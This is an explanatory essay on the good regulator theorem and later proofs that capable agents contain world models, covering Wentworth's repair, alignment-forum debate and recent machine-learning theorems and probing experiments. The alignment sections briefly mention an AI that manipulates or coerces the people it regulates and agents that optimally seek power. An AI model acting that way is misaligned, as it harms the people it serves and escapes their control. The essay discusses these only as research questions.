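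Virgo and colleagues prove that if a person knew the environment was in one of the states in ψ(x), and reasoned correctly from the agent's action and its next sensation, the conclusion would always fit the belief that the formula assigns to the agent's next state. This new belief can be vaguer than the evidence allows, because the agent may forget things, but it never excludes the truth. The agent's actions also make sense given its beliefs, because each belief implies that the goal is met now and will stay met.

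A second lizard, which never leaves its burrow, is also a good regulator because it too is never out at night. Its R contains "in by day" and "in at night", so the formula assigns it the belief that it is either day or night. This belief is true but uninformative, and it never changes.

The second lizard's model is as trivial as the doorstop's. At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects one by one. The beliefs that the theorem assigns to the detective would change with every clue and would reflect real knowledge of the case. Many systems of interest, they write, lie between these extremes, including many in artificial life. Such systems are partly coupled to their surroundings and partly rely on the environment's own dynamics. Da Costa and colleagues similarly suggest that, in their own theory, systems we think of as having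 minds may differ from simpler ones in how structured their generative models are.

The theorem also covers agents that regulate themselves, since G can be a set of the agent's own states, such as a safe range of body temperatures. Virgo and colleagues conclude informally that every system that regulates itself well must have a model of its *environment*. This is very close to what Kirchhoff, Friston and colleagues wanted to say about organisms in 2018. Virgo and colleagues' theorem would support that claim much better than Conant and Ashby's does, though it would not support everything in the free energy literature.

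| Claim about a system that persists | Does Virgo and colleagues' theorem support it? |
|---|---|
| An observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its surroundings | Yes, if it is deterministic and stays within a set of acceptable states |
| The beliefs assign probabilities, and the system lowers their free energy | No. The beliefs only separate what is possible from what is not |
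| It is close to an optimal model of its surroundings | No. Its model may be trivial |
| It uses a model to choose its actions | Only as an interpretation. The clockwork lizard consults nothing |

Supporters of the free energy principle may also want more than the theorem's kind of belief. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer chooses the agent's boundary, its goal and which set R to use, and that different choices give different beliefs. They suggest one way to make the goal less arbitrary, which is to let G contain all the states in which the system still exists. This would bring their theorem closer to Friston's starting point, that existing means staying within certain states.

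Virgo and colleagues see a resemblance between their ψ and the synchronisation map, since ψ comes from a set that the system never leaves and the synchronisation map comes from a steady state. But they do not know whether the two results are related in any precise way. Noise is probably the main obstacle. In the usual noisy systems with bell-curve distributions, random fluctuations eventually carry the system outside any finite limits, so a set such as "skin between 20 and 40 °C" cannot contain an R. Their theorem therefore does not apply to a lizard that stays within those limits for all but one minute of its life, and they consider it far from obvious how to extend the theorem to random systems.

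## Alignment forum arguments and Wentworth's repair of the theorem

The theorem of Virgo and colleagues allows an observer to assign beliefs to a lizard that follows a clock and uses no other information. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, however, want a result about what an AI system physically contains. If every sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its world, they can reason about the insides of systems that nobody has built yet and know what to look for once one is built. They have discussed the good regulator theorem mostly on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum.

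### Selection theorems

Wentworth came to these questions from biology. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he recalled that biologists describe *E. coli* as collecting information, keeping an internal model of the world and making decisions, yet model it mathematically as a simple dynamical system.

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, proposed a research programme on selection theorems, which are results about what kind of agent a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. The process could be evolution, the training of a neural network or competition for profit. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction for newcomers, adds the example of an AI researcher who discards some designs and keeps others.

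The Kelly criterion is one of Wentworth's examples. Suppose gamblers make a long series of independent bets and can stake any share of their wealth each time. Those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth will, with probability 1, have the highest long-run growth. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money, they stake a fifth of their wealth on heads at every toss. After enough tosses, these gamblers own most of the money, even if nobody values the logarithm of wealth for its own sake.

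Wentworth expected such theorems to help most with human values. Evolution selected human beings, so a theorem about what evolution favours might show what kind of thing a value is, which researchers need to know before they can align an AI with human values. He also hoped to find agents that arise by accident inside trained networks, and thought the main obstacle was that "we don't even understand what kind-of-thing we're supposed to look for".

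Others were more reserved. Rohin Shah, who summarised research for the Alignment Newsletter, thought researchers might well learn something from the programme about how AI systems will behave, but did not expect a theorem proving that catastrophe follows from intelligence alone. A reviewer with the username DragonGod liked the programme but doubted that "agent" is the right description of every system that matters, such as a language model that has only learned to predict text. Two years after the post, Thomas Kwa wrote that he had not seen much research of this kind.

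Wentworth listed the good regulator theorem among the existing selection theorems, but it fits poorly there. Regulator C from the worked example tosses a coin between two equally good actions and gets the same outcomes as regulator A, which does not randomise. Selection on outcomes alone favours neither, so it gives no reason to expect the surviving regulator's action to be a function of the system's state. The theorem fits only if selection also penalises needless randomness.

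### What Wentworth objected to in the 1970 paper

Wentworth published *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* in February 2021. He quotes the opening of Conant and Ashby's abstract, which ends with the claim that making a model is necessary, and calls it perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematics paper. When people make a model, he writes, they usually reconstruct a system's variables, parameters or structure from information about them. The abstract's claim is false if "making a model" has this usual meaning.

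He also accuses Conant and Ashby of changing the problem without telling the reader. They begin with a regulator that receives some input X, but their mathematics lets the regulator choose its action directly from the system's state S.

Wentworth's first correction restores X and assumes that X always determines S. The proof still works, and the result has slightly more content, because the regulator must now take the same action for all inputs that come from the same state. For example, a regulator that sometimes reads a Celsius thermometer and sometimes a Fahrenheit one must do the same thing at 20 °C as at 68 °F.

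His second correction covers inputs that leave the state uncertain. For these, Wentworth replaces entropy with expected utility, the average of a numerical score for each outcome. Given an input x, the regulator can do no better than act on the *posterior*, P(S|x), the probabilities for the system's state once x is known. If two inputs give the same posterior, the regulator faces the same decision, and one without needless variation will make the same choice. Wentworth was unsure whether this also held for minimum entropy, where the best choice for one input can depend on what the regulator does for the others. Harwood later dealt with the entropy version in an extension, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

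Both corrections still describe only the regulator's behaviour. They show that the regulator acts as if it had first worked out the state, or the probabilities, but a regulator made of three wires could also act that way.

### The repair

To say something about the regulator's insides, Wentworth adds a delay. The regulator receives X, stores a summary M of it, and discards the rest. Later it receives a second input, Y, which tells it what task, or "game", it faces. It then chooses its action from M and Y alone. He requires four things:

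1. The regulator's decisions are optimal in expected utility.
2. Information arrives in at least two rounds, and the regulator must keep what it learned in the first until it decides.
3. M holds as little information as it can without making any decision worse.
4. Whenever two first inputs give different posteriors, at least one later task has a different best action under each.

The conclusion is that for any two first inputs x and x′,

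M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S|x) = P(S|x′).

The first of the proof's two halves covers the case where x and x′ give the same posterior. Every later task is then the same problem after x as after x′, so the same plan is best for both. A summary that differed between x and x′ would store useless information, which the third condition forbids.

Now suppose the posteriors differ. By the fourth condition, the best actions differ on some task, and the regulator must be able to act differently when that task comes up. By then it has only M to rely on, so M must differ too. For simplicity, Wentworth assumes that each input has only one best plan. He says the conclusion still holds when plans tie, because a regulator that stores as little as possible will break ties the same way each time.

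### Two worlds and two tasks

In a hypothetical example, a driverless hospital van must sometimes cross a river, and the bridge is either open or closed. Each morning the van's computer receives one of four equally likely clues. In the evening, a dispatcher tells it to carry either a letter or a patient, and the computer chooses between the bridge and a long detour.

The detour scores 0 and crossing an open bridge scores 1. Arriving at a closed bridge scores −1 if the van is carrying a letter and −4 if it is carrying a patient. So a van carrying a letter should try the bridge if the bridge is more than 50% likely to be open, and a van carrying a patient should try it only if that chance is above 80%.

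| Morning clue | Chance that the bridge is open | Best route with a letter | Best route with a patient | Smallest sufficient memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio reports it open | 90% | bridge | bridge | 1 |
| Newspaper reports it open | 90% | bridge | bridge | 1 |
| A porter thinks it is open | 60% | bridge | detour | 2 |
| Radio reports it closed | 10% | detour | detour | 3 |

The van's memory does not need to record whether the news came from the radio or the newspaper, because both give the same posterior. It must distinguish the 90% clues from the 60% one, because the van might have to carry a patient. The memory therefore takes three values, one for each posterior, and holds 1.5 bits, compared with 2 bits for the clue itself.

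If the van carried only letters, it would need to store only "bridge" or "detour", which takes 0.81 bits. The 90% and 60% clues would then be stored as the same value. Wentworth's repair requires a model of the bridge because the evening's task is uncertain, and a regulator with one fixed job may need to store only its next action.

Two tasks are also only just enough to separate these clues. If a fifth clue put the chance at 70%, the van would take the same routes as at 60% and could store both as "2". The fourth condition would fail, and the memory would no longer carry the exact posterior. Separating those two clues would take a third task with a threshold between 60% and 70%.

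The theorem leaves open what the memory represents. The van could store "60%" or the instruction "bridge for letters, detour for patients". Both distinguish the same mornings, so both satisfy the theorem. Wentworth acknowledges that the posterior can be encoded in any way, but in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021) he describes the result as "an explicit Bayesian world model". The word "explicit" goes further than the proof, since few people would call a list of route instructions an explicit model of a bridge.

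Another commenter on Wentworth's post made the related objection that quite different systems can lead to the same optimal M, so one cannot recover the posterior from M without also knowing the strategies by which the regulator turns M into actions. The commenter would therefore say that the whole regulator encodes the posterior. In the van, an engineer who found a stored "2" could learn nothing about the bridge from it without the program that reads it.

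Wentworth also has to assume that the regulator has a separate memory through which all the early information passes. The same post on selection theorems says that the parts of the agent "are assumed to follow the causal structure", and the theorem then justifies calling one of them the model. An engineer who doesn't already know where the bottleneck is can't use the theorem to find that part. One reader suggested that researchers look inside a system for whatever it preserves between an early time and a later one, which would at least give them a candidate to test.

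### Whether the repair applies to trained networks

In the comments, Shah summarized the repair by applying it to a neural network. The training data are X. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the network in many small steps and stores information from the data in its weights, M. The network later classifies new images without access to the training data. Shah concluded that because the data come from the world, the weights must hold information about the world and in that sense model it. Wentworth suggested changes, such as making S the thing the network has to predict, and thought the final version was good enough.

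Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, went further and took the theorem to mean that networks trained on very complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. In a later review, he found it amazing that such conclusions were "provable (or provable-given-plausible-conditions)" rather than just conjectures. He wanted someone to publish a paper that others could cite in arguments about agency and about AI systems that model people.

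Wentworth called Kokotajlo's outline basically correct but warned that for any particular network, someone would have to decide carefully what counts as the system, the memory, the two inputs and the outcome. He regarded the theorem as a side project and didn't plan to write the paper. He was more interested in when a regulator's model gives the right answers and also mirrors the structure of its environment.

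The timing condition fits a trained network well, because the network receives its training data before the questions and its weights carry information from the data to the time when the questions arrive.

The optimality assumption fits less well, because gradient descent does not guarantee the best possible network. Kokotajlo's outline refers to networks that come close to optimal decisions, which the proof does not cover. In the van example, if letters and patients are equally common, the optimal van scores 0.35 on average. A van with only 1 bit of memory could store the 60% and 10% clues as one value and take the detour after either. It would score 0.325, or 93% of the maximum, but its memory would not distinguish a bridge that is probably open from one that is almost certainly closed.

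Minimal memory, the third condition, is the hardest to defend. Training usually rewards correct answers without penalising the network for every bit it stores, and large networks can memorise some of their training examples. Without this condition, half of the proof still holds, namely that different posteriors require different memories. But a plain copy of the data also meets that requirement, and the minimal-memory condition is needed to rule it out. A van that stored the recording of the radio bulletin would have everything it needed to work out the chance that the bridge is open, but most people would call the recording evidence about the bridge rather than a model of it.

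How easily the condition on tasks is met depends on the kind of network. Suppose training scores a network by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Any change in the correct probability then changes the best output, so a network asked about the bridge would have to distinguish 60% from 70%. This makes the condition much easier to meet, but only for facts that affect the answer to some question the network might face. Kokotajlo recognised this limit, and expected a network to store only what had mattered to its performance so far in training.

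The repair supports a conditional claim about networks, and nobody in the discussion showed that a real network meets the conditions. Kokotajlo's phrase "provable-given-plausible-conditions" is accurate if the emphasis is on "conditions". A later commenter recommended a different proof by Richens and Everitt, which covers agents that adapt to changes in their environment, because its assumptions seemed more realistic.

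Alex Turner, known for theorems on when optimal agents seek power, wondered whether Wentworth's result could be extended to prove that agents which seek power optimally must model the world. Power is roughly the ability to achieve many different goals, so an agent judging how much power a plan would give it must estimate how well it could do at many different tasks. This is close to Wentworth's fourth condition. Wentworth replied that he would expect such a theorem to hold, but it remained a conjecture in their exchange.

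### Streets full of garbage

Turner also made the sharpest criticism of the 1970 theorem in the discussion. He thought it "even dumber" than Wentworth had said, because its measure of success, low entropy, has nothing to do with good outcomes. In his example of the city whose streets fill with garbage, a regulator that does nothing leaves the streets filthy every day, so the outcome never varies and its entropy is zero. A regulator that fights the garbage sometimes fails for reasons beyond its control, so its outcomes vary and it scores worse.

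Turner conceded that chance failures conflict with the 1970 assumption that action and state together fix the outcome, but his example works without them. Suppose sweepers can clear the streets on calm days, but on windy days the litter blows back. Three days in four are calm, and the regulator knows the weather. If it sends the sweepers out every day, the streets are clean three quarters of the time and H(Z) is 0.81 bits. If it never sends them, the streets are always dirty and H(Z) is zero. This version satisfies every condition of the 1970 proof, and the regulator still minimizes entropy by doing nothing.

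One reader defended the paper by arguing that its "good" means good at keeping the output *regular*, and that Conant and Ashby never claimed that low entropy meant high utility. This is a fair reading of their definition, but it also means that an alignment writer can't use the 1970 theorem to draw conclusions about agents that are good at achieving their goals.

Wentworth answered that choosing a different outcome variable can turn an expected utility problem into an entropy problem. The construction first shifts the utilities so that none is above zero. It then adds coin tosses after each outcome, one for each unit of utility below zero, and uses the record of the tosses as the new Z. A bad outcome now produces a long random record, so minimising entropy favours avoiding it.

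Suppose clean streets have a utility of 0 and filthy ones a utility of −2, so that every filthy day adds two fair coin tosses. The idle regulator now produces 2 bits of entropy. The sweeping regulator produces less, 1.31 bits, made up of the original 0.81 bits and an average of 0.5 bits from the tosses on the quarter of days that are filthy. Sweeping is therefore the better policy.

But if filthy streets have a utility of −1, the idle regulator produces 1 bit and the sweeping one produces 1.06. Entropy then favours garbage, though sweeping still has the higher expected utility. Another commenter found the cause. The entropy of the new record includes the entropy of the original outcome, which has to be cancelled out. The corrected number of random bits to add after an outcome z is

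−mU(z) + log₂ p(z) − c,

where m is a positive scaling factor and c is a constant that keeps the number from going below zero. The commenter found this a bit weird, because the amount of randomness now depends on p(z), the very probability that the regulator is trying to control.

Turner accepted that Wentworth's construction should work once one drops the assumptions of determinism and full observation, but still thought Conant and Ashby should have justified their measure. Wentworth agreed that the original was "still awful" and that its proof "does not work with the construction I just gave". The coin tosses make the outcome random even when the action and the state are fixed, but the 1970 lemma needs a single outcome for each pair of action and state. Turner's objection therefore still applies to the original theorem, but not to the repair, which uses expected utility from the start.

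### Accurate and inaccurate citations

Three days after Wentworth's post, gokererdogan (2021), in *good regulator theorem*, asked what the theorem means for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. With a *model-based* method, the system learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses the predictions to plan, while with a *model-free* method it learns directly which actions lead to reward. People usually take the theorem as a strong argument for model-based methods. In the note, gokererdogan rejects this argument because what the theorem calls a model is only a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state, and model-free methods produce policies too. This reading matches the theorem, although gokererdogan had relied on Scholten's primer and had not read the 1970 paper.

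*Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) calls the main theorem "correct but trivial" and distinguishes it from the original paper's more interesting conclusion, that an agent can act optimally only if it has a model of the system.

Alicea and colleagues go further, recasting the theorem to explain how autonomous learning systems might use "a compressed global representation (world model)". Their claim needs a stronger reading of the theorem, because the regulator in the 1970 proof only observes the state and acts, without compressing anything or representing the whole system. Wentworth's repair might support part of the claim, since its regulator must compress what it observes, but this applies only to a system that must store information for tasks it cannot predict.

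An editor who featured Harwood's explainer on LessWrong was surprised that so much work relies on such a limited theorem. The editor suggested that people may assume its basic idea is right and that modifications like Wentworth's will fix it. Such modifications may work in some cases, but a writer who relies on Wentworth's version should cite it and check that its four conditions hold, since they are not in the 1970 paper.

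### Whether an aligned AI needs a model of human values

One commenter on the explainer applied the theorem to alignment itself. The commenter quotes it as stating that every good regulator "must contain a model" of its system, and argues that people then make two mistakes. First, they imagine a model of human values as a fixed list of goals or rules, although people's values are still forming and people keep meeting situations that no list covers. The commenter argues that an aligned AI would need a model of how people generate, adapt and rank their values, which the commenter calls a functional model of intelligence. Second, people forget to ask what the AI is regulating. In the commenter's view, an AI that regulates people to bring about certain results is much more likely to manipulate or coerce them than one that regulates its own behaviour.

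The second point is good, and it amounts to asking what S, R and Z are, which doesn't require a theorem. The argument against fixed lists doesn't require one either, because a list can go out of date regardless of what Conant and Ashby proved.

The theorem does not support the intermediate step, from good regulation to a model of values inside the machine. Suppose an AI books holidays by showing its user three hotels and reserving whichever one the user picks. If the user always picks the hotel they like best of the three, the booking is a function of what the user wants, as the 1970 theorem requires, but the knowledge of what makes a good holiday stays in the user's head. An AI that asked permission before every action could similarly respect many values without containing a model of any of them.

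A defender could reply that an AI can't always ask, because it may have to make thousands of decisions an hour, or decisions its user can't judge. This is a reasonable argument, and Wentworth's repair suits it better than the original theorem. Let S be what the user wants, X the conversations so far and Y a situation that comes up later, when the user is asleep. If the AI must act as well as possible with the smallest possible memory, and the situations are varied enough, its memory must contain the probabilities of the different things the user might want. That is a model of one person's wishes, which is much less than a functional model of intelligence. The result also may not apply to a real assistant, which may not act optimally and may have memory to spare.

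An AI with a perfect model of human values could use it to serve those values or to work against them. Suppose someone reprogrammed the hospital van to make deliveries go as badly as possible. Each time it had to choose between the bridge and the detour, it would take the route the original program would have rejected. It would still have to distinguish the 90%, 60% and 10% mornings, so its smallest sufficient memory would hold the same three values.

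## Proofs and experiments on world models in AI agents

To show that the van's memory must hold the odds on the bridge, Wentworth had to assume that the van makes perfect decisions and has the smallest possible memory. Since 2024, machine-learning researchers have proved theorems about agents that sometimes fail and may have more memory than they need. They cite Conant and Ashby as forerunners but don't use their 1970 proof.

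The theorems define "world model" more narrowly than current usage does. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people now apply the term to models of how a system changes, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together.

### Agents that cope with changed conditions

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked whether an agent has to know what causes what in order to act well when conditions change. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't relearn the job by experimenting on the patients.

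In their set-up, the agent makes a single decision, which affects its score but not the circumstances it is judging. *Regret* is the amount by which its average score falls short of the best possible. The agent must keep its regret low under a large family of changes, such as fixing a variable at a chosen value, or doing so with a certain probability. The agent is told which change has occurred.

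Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever an infection is more than 50% likely. An observer knows this rule but doesn't know how common the infection is. The observer asks what share of patients would have to receive a perfect vaccine before the doctor stopped treating, and the doctor says 37.5%. At that point the chance of infection must be 50%. If p is the infection rate without the vaccine, then 0.625 × p = 0.5, so p is 80%.

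Similar questions reveal what an agent believes about cause and effect. Once every patient has taken a drug that lowers fevers, a doctor who knows that infection causes fever will stop taking a normal temperature as a sign that a patient has no infection, while a doctor who thinks that fever causes infection will expect the drug to prevent infections too.

Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all such decisions, an optimal agent's choices determine the full network of causes and probabilities behind its score. If the agent has a little regret, an observer can still recover an approximate network, with errors roughly proportional to the regret, though some weak causes may be missing. The proof makes the strong assumption that the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable. They expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal only part of the network.

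They accurately describe the 1970 theorem as showing only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. They add that "some imagination is needed" to get from this result to the usual lesson about models. Their own proof doesn't depend on the theorem.

### Agents that pursue many goals

The doctor has one aim and faces many conditions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which the environment stays the same and the goals vary.

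The proofs assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, and these probabilities stay the same over time. The agent sees the whole state. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible events such as a robot smashing a vase.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these into a sequence or offer a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

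The agent is a rule that gives one action for each history and goal. It has a failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed at a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that, for n greater than 1, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with

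|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

A world model here means a set of estimates of how likely each action, taken in each state, is to lead to each possible next state. For example, if a warehouse robot's push opens a stiff door 80% of the time, an accurate world model would put the probability of the door opening after a push at about 80%.

| Goal depth, n | Failure rate, δ | Largest possible error in P̂ |
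|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

The bound barely constrains the estimate at depth 2, but at depth 101 it puts the estimate between 74% and 86%. Even an agent with a very high failure rate reveals an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

The bound is less useful for rare events. If a push sets off an alarm 1% of the time, the error at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 could be as large as 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the probability itself. Even if the robot met the theorem's conditions, it could be impossible to tell from its choices whether a push ever sets off the alarm.

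### How the choices reveal the probabilities

The proof works by giving the agent a goal with two alternatives and watching its first action. Suppose the robot has a red button and a blue button. It presses one of them and then pushes the door ten times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times.

If k is 7, the chance of seven openings or fewer is 32%, so the best possible robot presses blue. If k is 8, the chance of eight or fewer is 62%, so it presses red. It switches at eight out of ten, which gives an estimate of 0.8. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 might still press blue when k is 8, because blue's 38% chance of success is more than half of red's 62%. It would then switch at nine, giving an estimate of 0.9.

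More pushes give a finer estimate, and the observer can repeat the procedure for every state, action and next state. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof requires the agent to be competent only at a small set of goals like these, not at every goal of depth n.

These goals are rather artificial. An ordinary warehouse robot has no reason to prefer a door that opens at most seven times in ten, so it could be very good at its job and still press the buttons at random. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of simple tasks would also reveal a world model, but leave finding them to future work.

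### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound gives no useful information at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could extract any from the agent's choices. If an agent's goals must all be met immediately after its first action, even an optimal agent's choices put no limit on the transition probabilities.

Suppose the robot's goal is to have the door open at the next step, and it chooses to push instead of pull. Pushing is the best choice if it works 90% of the time and pulling works 80%, but also if the figures are 2% and 1%, so choosing correctly only requires knowing which action is more likely to work.

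This exception covers the situation closest to the 1970 theorem, in which the regulator acts once and the outcome follows. The result also doesn't apply to a thermostat, because a thermostat has only one goal.

### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action in each state could lead to at most five next states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The table gives the average error for different maximum goal depths.

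| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Each agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The procedure still worked well, which suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice.

However, these agents were model-based, meaning that they estimated the transition probabilities from their training and used those estimates to choose their actions. The procedure used only their choices, but the agents already had a model to find. The experiment therefore tests whether the procedure can recover a model. It does not show whether agents built without one acquire one.

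Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents themselves. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action an average of 100 times. Estimating a probability of 20% from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03, which is close to the lowest figure in the table.

### Which claims the theorem supports

| Claim | Does the 2025 theorem support it? |
|---|---|
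| Function claim | It assumes this. The agent takes one action for each history and goal. |
| Title claim | No. It covers only agents that are competent at many goals with several steps. |
| Internal-model claim | In part. The agent's behaviour as a whole contains the information, but no part of the agent need represent it. |
| Model-building claim | In part. Any training that produces such an agent also produces the information, but a designer need not begin with a model. |
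| Quality claim | Yes, for these agents. If the recovered model is too inaccurate, the agent can't have a low failure rate at deep goals. |

Richens and colleagues give new support for the quality claim by judging the recovered model against the real transition probabilities. The claim is therefore no longer true by definition, as it was when Ann's rule for calling in drivers counted as a good model because it worked. But the theorem doesn't constrain Ann, who has only one task. An accurate model also doesn't guarantee success, since an agent may plan badly.

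Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". In machine learning, "model-free" usually describes a training method. The theorem shows that if such a method produces a general agent, an observer could extract a world model from that agent. It does not show that model-free training fails, and a designer might reasonably prefer to let an agent learn its world model this way.

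An agent does not necessarily use the model that an observer can extract from it. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 values of k for each, a table of 100,000 entries could list the right button for every question of this kind at depth 101. The observer could work out all the probabilities from this table, but an agent could look up its answers there without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues accept this, writing that they prove the existence of a world model in the agent's policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

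A defender could reply that a table covering *every* goal of depth n would be too large to store, so a real agent would have to calculate its answers from something more compact. This argument is quite persuasive, but it relies on storage limits, which the theorem does not address.

Their account of the 1970 theorem contains a small error. They write that an agent that minimises entropy "must have a deterministic policy", but regulator C minimises entropy and tosses a coin to choose between two equally good actions. They correctly say that the policy could be to take the same action in every state, and they do not count a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

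### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or can't fully observe their environment.

For random agents, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that always tossed a coin between the red and blue buttons, and then did as well as possible, would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would give no information. Randomness also weakens the guarantee. For the stiff door, at depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.06 to 0.10.

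Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The observer can offer the robot a choice between the door opening several times in a row and staying shut once. The best possible robot prefers seven openings in a row (a 21% chance) to one failure (20%), but it prefers one failure to eight openings in a row (17%). From these two choices, the observer can work out that the door opens between 79.7% and 81.2% of the time. The button game with ten pushes gave a much rougher estimate.

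The result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, as it would to a robot without sensors in a dark warehouse. The goals set no time limit, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as necessary. The robot needs to know only how often the door opens, so that it can choose the first button. The theorem does not explain how a robot without sensors could have learned this.

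Cifuentes gives several reasons for caution. The goals refer to real states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not always need to know the hidden world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. Only this last caveat might apply to the 2025 theorem, because its agent sees the whole state but has unlimited time to reach its goals.

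### What an agent must remember

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that starts in one of several environments and has to find out which. By contrast, Richens and Everitt's agent knows which change has occurred, and the agent in the 2025 theorem has only one environment.

Suppose a robot works in two warehouses that look identical at a certain junction, but the loading bay is to the left in one and to the right in the other. If the robot's memory were the same at both junctions, it would behave the same way and go wrong in at least one warehouse. A robot that does well in both must therefore have detected a difference between them earlier and kept it in memory.

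Yamin and colleagues give a quantitative bound for this. Suppose every good route passes through the junction, a wrong turn lowers the robot's score by 10 points, and its average score is within 1 point of the best possible in both warehouses. If future points count almost as much as present ones, someone who saw only the robot's memory at the junction could name the warehouse correctly at least 90% of the time.

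Like Wentworth's repair, this theorem is about what an agent must store before it acts, but it allows some mistakes and any amount of spare memory. It also proves less, because the robot could satisfy it by storing a single bit for the warehouse, which few people would call a world model.

To get a fuller model, Yamin and colleagues add the condition that the memory must be good enough to predict the value of each action for a set of goals that reward the agent according to where its next step takes it. An observer can then decode approximate transition probabilities from the memory. But an agent that can predict all these values can already predict much of what will happen next, so the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion.

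Yamin and colleagues state the good regulator theorem by repeating the title of the 1970 paper, but neither of their proofs uses the theorem.

### Looking inside a trained network

All these theorems start from how well an agent performs. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* instead looks for a model inside the network, and does not count even perfect performance as evidence of one. For example, a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table without having a model of the game in any useful sense. The paper sets the 1970 theorem aside because its premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". This is fair, since few networks have access to the whole state of their environment or act optimally.

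The paper illustrates its own definition of a world model with a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera sends pictures of a living room to a network, which controls the motors. The network's intermediate activations are the numbers it computes between the picture and the motor command. They contain a world model if a simple function can turn them into a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The function is usually linear, which means it only multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds the results. It has to be simple because a complicated function could work out the position itself, so finding one would reveal little about the network.

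Three further tests rule out trivial cases.

| The model is | if | For the vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| learned | no equally simple function can read it from the input | the position can't be read directly from the camera's pixels |
| emergent | no equally simple function can read it from the output | the position can't be read from the motor commands |
| causal | changing it changes the output accordingly | if an experimenter edits the stored position, the robot steers as if it were there |

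Being able to read facts from a network's activations is not enough to show that the network learned them. Researchers have found that linear functions can read places and dates from the activations of language models. But simple counts of which words appear together already contain a rough map of such facts, so the networks may not have learned much of it.

Testing whether a representation inside a network affects its output requires changing that representation. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that one of its units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. They could make the network generate positive or negative text by fixing this unit at different values.

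A similar experiment used a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's activations with a linear function. When they edited the activations to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to fit that position, even when it was unlike any in the training data. Researchers later found that the network also relies on fragile rules of thumb, so its representation of the board explains only part of its behavior.

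Richens and colleagues object that such experiments risk circular reasoning, because expecting a network to respond sensibly to an edited board amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. But the experimenters can edit the board and see what happens without assuming this, and the predictions might not have changed.

This definition covers the present state of the world but not the effects of actions. A vacuum cleaner could pass every test without any information about where it would end up if it turned left, and that is the kind of information Richens and colleagues mean by a world model. They point out that an agent's behaviour is a function of its activations, so the activations of any sufficiently general agent must encode the transition probabilities. But there may be no simple function that can read the probabilities from the activations. Evidence for the internal-model claim would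 have to come from experiments on particular networks, such as the Othello experiment.

### Two looser citations

Alicea and colleagues restate the 1970 theorem as requiring that a good regulator "contain a good approximation" of its system. This implies both that the regulator contains a model and that the model is accurate, and the 1970 proof supports neither claim. The 2025 theorem might support a similar claim for an agent with many goals, since it bounds the model's errors.

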